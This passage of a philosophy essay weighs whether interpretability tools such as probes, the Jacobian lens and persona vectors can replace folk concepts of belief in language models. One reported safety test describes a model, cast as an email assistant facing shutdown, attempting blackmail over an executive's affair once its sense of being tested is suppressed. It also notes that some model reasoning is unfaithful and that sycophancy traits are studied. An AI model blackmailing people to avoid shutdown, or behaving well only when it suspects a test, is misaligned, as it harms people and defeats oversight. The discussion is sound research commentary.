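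Its central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be endless, because someone who believes that it will rain arguably also believes that it will rain or pigs can fly, and likewise for any other sentence added after "or". Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes. He also wants the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. For Inspector Clouseau, it would show whether he reached his conclusion from his beliefs about the hotel, the train or both.

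No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Chalmers notes that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is often an inaccurate account of why it answered as it did, so that reasoning can't be relied on as a log. Probes can be more reliable. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to read from its activations which squares held which pieces. When they altered the activations for a square, its moves fit the altered board. But they had to decide in advance what to look for, so probes like these would miss anything unexpected, which a log should also record.

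A log written in the wrong terms could also miss a judgment that the network was making. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes for the Othello network gave very different results when researchers classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

### Goals and models

An eliminativist might object that a thought log is like an instrument for measuring the phlogiston in a metal, because it is meant to record things that don't exist. In reply, Chalmers grants the Churchlands that belief and desire are crude categories and expects researchers to improve on them. He proposes *generalised propositional attitudes*, which can include unfamiliar kinds of attitude and contents that are not shaped like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. Even a system without a mind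 can have them. A thermostat, for example, can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. Chalmers thinks that even if science drops belief and desire, it will keep something like models and goals, because it is hard to explain people or AI systems without them. An account of the algorithm alone might predict a system's behaviour better, but people might not be able to follow it, and it would not give the system's reasons.

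Chalmers concedes a lot with this answer. Churchland never denied that brains represent the world, and one of his points in activation space could count as a generalised attitude. Chalmers could therefore be right that such attitudes will survive even if Churchland is right about belief. The claim that these attitudes exist is also hard to refute, because even thermostats count as having them, and Churchland made the same complaint about the alchemist's spirits.

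But Chalmers keeps the demanding principle at the core of folk psychology, that a system with a desire tends to do what it believes will satisfy it. A science that kept this principle and replaced only the words "belief" and "desire" would revise folk psychology. Generalised attitudes do cover cases where asking what a system believes has no answer, such as the mouse's map. Whether they improve prediction depends on the system. Calling 70 degrees the thermostat's goal adds nothing to knowing its setting, whereas the Othello network's map of the board helps explain its choices across many games.

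### Belief without feeling and belief by degrees

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes for beliefs include feelings, which makes them hard to apply to language models. In 2023 he offered a modified concept, *belief\**, which Chalmers describes as a way to avoid questions about consciousness. A model can believe\* that the ice is thin if it asserts this, draws conclusions from it and plans accordingly, whether or not it feels anything.

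Belief\* is the ordinary concept of belief with a condition removed. It settles a question that the ordinary concept leaves open, but it was not meant to yield new predictions. Anyone who expects the model to warn skaters because it believes\* that the ice is thin would expect the same of something that believed this in the ordinary sense.

*Credence*, or degree of belief, does better on prediction. It gives the chance of rain at which the woman should start taking her umbrella. A single number also accounted for much of the variation in language models' answers about a patient. The evidence from intervention is weaker, because that number came from the models' answers rather than from changing their activations.

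Credence also leaves some of the awkward cases unsolved. It suits someone who is unsure whether it will rain, but not the woman who sincerely denies that opening an umbrella indoors brings bad luck and still never does it. Her words fit a credence near zero, while her behaviour fits a higher one. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict changes with the prompt may similarly have beliefs relative to a context rather than one stable belief. Credence also refines belief without removing the proposition, since a credence is still a credence *that* something is so.

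### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with speech instead of belief. They looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for activations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change at one layer affects the top of the network:

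**J** = average of ∂**h**′/∂**h**

Here **h** is the residual stream vector at the chosen layer, and **h**′ is the final vector for the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. The model uses a matrix to turn final vectors into token scores, and multiplying **J** by that matrix gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

The averaging matters because a direction can raise a word's score in one text by accident. Suppose moving along one direction changes the score for "spider" by 1, 2 and 3 in three texts, and moving along another changes it by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens picks out only the first direction.

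The *J-space* consists of the vectors formed by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of the activations accounted for at most 10 per cent of their variance. Its contents were meaningful only from about a third of the way up the network until shortly before the output.

Gurnee and colleagues first tested the model's reports of what it was thinking of. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's overall representation of each of various concepts into a J-space part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59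 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest with equal strength.

The model also had some control over these contents. When it had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the lens. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". Telling the model to ignore a concept worked only partly, and made the concept more active than if nobody had mentioned it.

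The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so a link with report is unsurprising. The results on reasoning are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" in its J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained that word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. The same swap of France for China could also change the model's answers about a capital, a language and a continent, but only 76 of 192 such swaps worked across 16 types of question. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in the J-space.

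### Writing Spanish and thinking about Spanish

The J-space bears most directly on belief because it leaves out some of the information that guides the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

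Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To break the lines in the right places, a model has to track their length. While the model only continued the text, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

It is unclear whether the model counts as believing that the line had 46 characters while it was just writing, because the information guided the writing but was not in a form that the model could report or reason with. Stich raised a similar problem about people in 1978. He used the term *subdoxastic* for states that help to produce beliefs but that people cannot become aware of or combine freely with other beliefs in inference, such as those the visual system uses to judge depth. The J-space lets researchers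 measure and manipulate something like his distinction between these states and beliefs.

The J-space does not neatly separate occurrent thought from everything else a network does. "Spanish" was in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, but only report and inference depended on it, so a concept can be present without being used. Removing the strongest J-space contents nearly eliminated the model's two-step reasoning but barely harmed its answers to multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the tasks that can bypass the J-space, but someone who effortlessly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has still made a judgment. So the J-space seems closer to deliberate thought than to occurrent belief as a whole.

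Its contents also specify less than beliefs do. The lens's list of single tokens, like a list of dictionary features, does not show how the concepts combine or whether the model believes what they describe.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' safety tests illustrates the problem. The model played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that the same executive planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. Without intervention, the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71 per cent of runs, and the model never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, its reasoning described the scenario as a test in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The natural explanation is that the model had been judging the scenario to be a test. The presence of the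 word "fake" explains its restraint only if the model was applying the word to its own situation. Researchers can use the J-space to find and change parts of a judgment, but they still need the concept of a judgment to describe what they changed.

### How much the J-space explains

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the *global workspace*, a mechanism thought to share selected information among the brain's specialised systems. They see close parallels in the J-space's limited contents and its role in flexible reasoning. They also point out that loops between brain areas keep information active in the human workspace, whereas a transformer handles each token in a single pass up through its layers. They expect the brain's workspace to use dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares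 its units with the rest of the network. About 25 J-space directions are active at once, compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. However, many of these directions stand for words with overlapping meanings, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

One of their suggestions led to an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about croissants and the Louvre, which implies France without naming it. They told the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Both tasks require the model to grasp that the passage is about France, so the new concept does better here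 than saying the model believes this, which does not predict the difference.

It is less certain that the J-space is a single thing. In a response included in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin and three colleagues find strong evidence that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one stream with shared mechanisms, since representations useful for arithmetic and for fiction might become available through different mechanisms. They also doubt that the real boundary between these representations and others follows the model's vocabulary, which has separate tokens for "dog" and "DOG" but perhaps none for a sheepdog. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced the core findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B,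 expects the lens to be good for generating hypotheses but to produce many false positives.

### Persona vectors

Some of what a model does seems to depend more on its character than on any particular belief or desire. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They gave the model opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be frank, and asked it the same questions under both. They then subtracted the average activations for the frank answers from those for the flattering ones to get the vector for sycophancy.

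Adding such a vector made the model show the trait. Measuring the model's activations along the vector before it replied helped predict how strongly the reply would show the trait, though mostly by distinguishing between very different instructions. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the more of the trait it acquired, even when the training data had another purpose. Adding the vector *during* training removed some of the pressure to move in that direction, so the model acquired less of the trait.

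Talk of beliefs does little to explain why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Persona vectors help predict and prevent such changes, so they do well by the standard for successors. But they replace a different part of folk psychology, the traits that people have always used alongside beliefs to explain one another.

A model can also have a trait without a corresponding motive. Chalmers, discussing a sycophancy feature in an earlier Claude model, notes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy or the goal of flattering anyone. A persona vector does not show whether a model flatters people because it wants their approval or because it has learned a manner of speaking. It also cannot predict what the model will say to please someone, because that depends on what the person thinks. To flatter a user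 who thinks the earth is flat, for example, the model has to represent that belief.

### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede doubt that any of these internal measures can identify an attitude without evidence about how the model behaves in different settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. Someone planning an outdoor wedding may think it will probably stay dry and still plan as if it will rain, because a mistake could ruin the wedding. The next day, with an identical forecast, the same person may leave their umbrella at home. Their belief should be the same on both days because the evidence is the same, but what they accept has changed with the stakes. A truth probe or the Jacobian lens might respond in the same way to belief and acceptance.

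Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour and to vary a model's training, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of a conversation it retains. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where researchers studying weakly electric fish had tested them with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, the researchers tried small local signals instead and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier tests would have missed.

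They are right that a probe reading from one setting cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. But behavioural evidence is also limited, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Their proposal also doesn't supply a successor to belief. They suggest classifying what a model does by its moves in conversation, such as asking, challenging and asserting. An eliminativist who adopted that scheme would again face Baker's demand to explain assertion without belief.

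The distinction between belief and acceptance is a rather good improvement on the folk category. It predicts that some of a system's commitments will change when only the stakes change, and it explains why the wedding planner seems both to believe and not to believe that it will rain. Researchers could apply it to a language model by keeping a forecast fixed while making the consequences of getting wet worse, and reading a truth probe and the J-space each time. If the model's plans changed but the internal signal for rain did not, that would be evidence that the signal tracks what the model believes rather than what it is prepared to act on.
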